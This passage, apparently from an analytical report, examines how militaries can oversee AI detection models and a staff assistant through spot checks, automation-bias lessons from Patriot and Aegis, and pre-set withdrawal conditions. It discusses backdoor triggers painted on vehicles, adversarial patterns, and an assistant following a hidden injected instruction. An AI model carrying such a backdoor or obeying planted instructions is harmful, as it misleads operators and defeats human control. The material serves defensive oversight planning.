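Missed detections matter most when an enemy is hiding something. In the RAND scenario, people had time to look at only a small share of the material, so they reviewed what the models had detected. A reviewer working this way can reject a decoy but won't see a lorry that the models missed. Human review therefore protects against hiding only if analysts also search some of the footage that the models marked as empty.

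The second error killed three people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that these were two of only 11 Patriot launches. The second shootdown came after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the Patriot incidents, a person had confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. Army training had relied on rote drills, and operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

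More scepticism does not guarantee a better result. The US Navy trained crews of its similar Aegis system to rely on their own judgement. In 1988 the Aegis on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, under great stress and already fighting Iranian ships, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

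These cases involved air-defence crews with very little time, so they may overstate the problem for an analyst who sorts video in an office. But an analyst whose only job is to approve a machine's decisions faces a different problem. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that people in that role lose concentration and eventually the skill to judge those decisions. John Hawley, who first encountered Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a CNAS paper (2017) that the human side of automation is often harder to fix than the technology.

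The ministry could make review more useful by having analysts judge some of the footage before they see the model's answer. It could also mix in footage in which the vehicles are already known, which would keep analysts attentive and show how often they simply agree with the model. Both measures take time away from other footage, and decoys add to the time pressure by creating more alerts to check.

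### The comparison with electronic warfare

Zhang and colleagues compared military AI with electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar, in the Second World War. Each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices, and the side that adapted faster gained an advantage. To do so, it had to quickly notice when the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement.

For AI, the researchers expected that developing a fix would take days to weeks. Sending out new software would take hours, and training people to work differently would take weeks. They could not give a typical time for noticing an attack, because that depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks.

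To see how much each step matters, suppose a new pattern hides 20 vehicles a day from the drone model. Analysts check a random share of the footage and recognise every vehicle in it. Once they find the pattern, a fix takes seven days.

| Footage checked | Average time to notice | Vehicles hidden before anyone notices | Vehicles hidden before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 days | about 110 | about 250 |
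| 5% | 1.6 days | about 30 | about 170 |

Checking more footage helps, but most of the benefit disappears if the force keeps relying on the model while waiting for the fix. Taking the model out of use immediately saves another 140 vehicles in each case, minus any that the fallback method misses.

Statistical alerts can help planners detect some attacks sooner. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the statistical properties of their altered voice recordings, the quieter, noisier and lower-quality ones fell into clearly separate groups, but the computed attack was much harder to distinguish. For language models, David C recommends recording failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

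The comparison with electronic warfare is weakest when a single success is enough for the enemy. Someone who has planted a backdoor can leave it unused for years, then paint the trigger on every vehicle on the morning of an offensive. Spot checks before that day would find nothing. If the offensive succeeds within hours, a fix that arrives a week later is useless. The same applies to a pattern that the enemy saves for one convoy. Against such attacks, a force has to limit in advance how much it relies on the model.

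Retraining may also fail to solve the problem because, as with adversarial training, a fix for one pattern may not stop the next. The new version needs testing before units can rely on it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more prompt injections even left them easier to hijack.

### Conditions for withdrawing a system

Before anything goes wrong, a force can set the conditions for withdrawing a system, while it has time to calculate how often they would cause a false alarm. If it waits until something has gone wrong, it will have to decide under pressure, when many people already depend on the system.

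In the launcher example, the model normally detects 80 per cent of launchers. The air force could have analysts examine random sites without the model's help, and stop using the model to clear routes if it had detected 11 or fewer of the last 20 launchers the analysts found. A model working normally would do this badly only about 1 per cent of the time. If the enemy covered every launcher with the pattern and detection fell to 20 per cent, a set of 20 would almost certainly trigger the rule. If the enemy covered only 30 per cent of them, average detection would be 62 per cent, and a set of 20 would trigger the rule only about one time in three.

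The checks take up much of the analysts' time. Analysts need to examine about 40 random sites to find 20 launchers, and they have time for only 100 sites in total. They would then find about 76 launchers in all, compared with 94 if they examined only sites that the model had flagged. The air force could spread the checks over several weeks, but it would then take longer to notice an attack.

The air force cannot replace these checks by parking its own launchers in view of the drone. Doing so would reveal a damaged camera or a bad software update, but the launchers would not carry the enemy's pattern.

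Other conditions can depend on events. The table gives examples for the launcher model and the staff assistant.

| What happens | What the force does | When normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails the check on 20 launchers | Analysts clear routes | A corrected model passes a test with the enemy's pattern |
| The enemy captures a drone with the model's weights | The model alone can no longer clear a route | A red team with the weights fails to hide launchers from the model and its second sensor |
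| The radar breaks down | The camera model only chooses sites for analysts | The radar works again |
| The supplier changes the assistant without notice | Staff return to the tested version | The new version passes the same attacks and some new ones |
| The assistant follows a hidden instruction | It loses all its tools but can still draft text | Testers repeat the attack and the new limits stop it |

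Most of these responses restrict the system without switching it off. If an enemy learned that a few successful patterns would make the air force abandon its model, it could leave some patterned launchers where analysts were sure to find them. A few sheets would then cause the air force to give up a useful system, which might otherwise take a cyberattack. The enemy gains less from this trick if the air force only returns the model to a narrower use.

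Someone also has to be available to apply the conditions. In the United States, the authorising official can refuse to accept a system's cybersecurity risk, but may not be available if a headquarters needs to stop relying on a model at night. The plan should name a duty officer who can restrict the system at once, and a different person, outside the programme delivering it, who decides when normal use resumes. Analysts should practise the fallback regularly. In the example they needed six hours to study a site, and they may need longer if they have not done it for a year.
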